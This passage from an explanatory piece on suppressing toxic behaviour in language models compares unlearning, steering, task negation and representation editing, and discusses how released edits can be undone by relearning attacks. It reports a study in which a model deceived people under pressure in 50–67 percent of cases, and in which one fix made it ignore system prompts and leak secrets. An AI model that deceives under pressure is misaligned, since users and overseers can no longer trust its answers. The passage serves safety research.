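Other users will fine-tune the model. Their data may unintentionally contain some abusive text, and the refusal experiment suggests that a small amount can matter. The developer can't prevent this, but can publish the toxicity test with the model and ask users to rerun it after training.

None of this stops someone who wants the behavior back from downloading the unedited weights if those are already public. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites position papers arguing that unlearning alone can't control what people can make a released model produce. Making an edit harder to reverse also has drawbacks. The same paper finds that two edits can look equally resistant to relearning while one leaves the model much worse at learning new tasks, which would defeat much of the purpose of releasing weights. Tang and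 Khanna made their edit survive a ten-step attack by simulating the attack during training, but each training step took ten times as much computation and the model became worse at using its context.

I expect most developers would find the weaker edit acceptable for toxic text, since it is meant to protect ordinary users from abuse they didn't prompt.

 For a dangerous skill it would not be.

### Serving users with different needs

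Now take a company that uses one model to answer schoolchildren and to help moderators label abuse. The moderators' version has to read slurs, quote them and explain why they are offensive. Steering suits this well because the strength can differ between requests, even when the server processes them together. For request $j$, the server computes

$$h'_j = h_j - \alpha_j s$$

with $\alpha_j = 0$ for a moderator and a positive value for a child. The company has to protect that setting, since a mistake in it gives a child the unedited model. Conditional steering is less suitable for the moderators, because their requests are full of the language that sets off the detector.

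With negation, the company could run two full models or load a negated LoRA update only for the children. Using one negated model for everyone is riskier, because a moderator's tool may need to reproduce abusive text exactly, and subtracting a toxic vector makes that text less probable. The negated model might also label abuse less accurately, but the toxicity experiments with negation don't test this, since they measure only what a model writes.

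REPO could be an even worse fit, because it is designed to make the model's internal representations of toxic and harmless text indistinguishable. A classifier that reads the final activations would have little information for telling them apart, although activations in earlier layers might still differ between the two. Sepahvand and colleagues did not test this.

Tang and Khanna show how an edit to the weights can go wrong when a behavior is unwanted only in some contexts. One of their baselines trained the model to answer under pressure exactly as it would without it. Deception almost disappeared, but the model also began to ignore harmless system prompts and stopped keeping secrets it had been asked to keep. They call this context blindness, and standard ability tests did not detect it. Their own method avoided most of the damage by training on answers that explicitly mention the pressure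 before declining to give in, and by including legitimate uses of system prompts in the training data. It reduced deception from 50–67 percent to 1–2.5 percent, and the model followed other instructions about as well as before.

A company that wants a single set of weights for both groups could apply the second idea by including examples of quoting, explaining and labeling abuse in the text on which the edit must preserve the model's behavior. It would also have to test the model on those tasks directly, because a low toxicity score could just mean that the model no longer repeats the words a moderator asks about.
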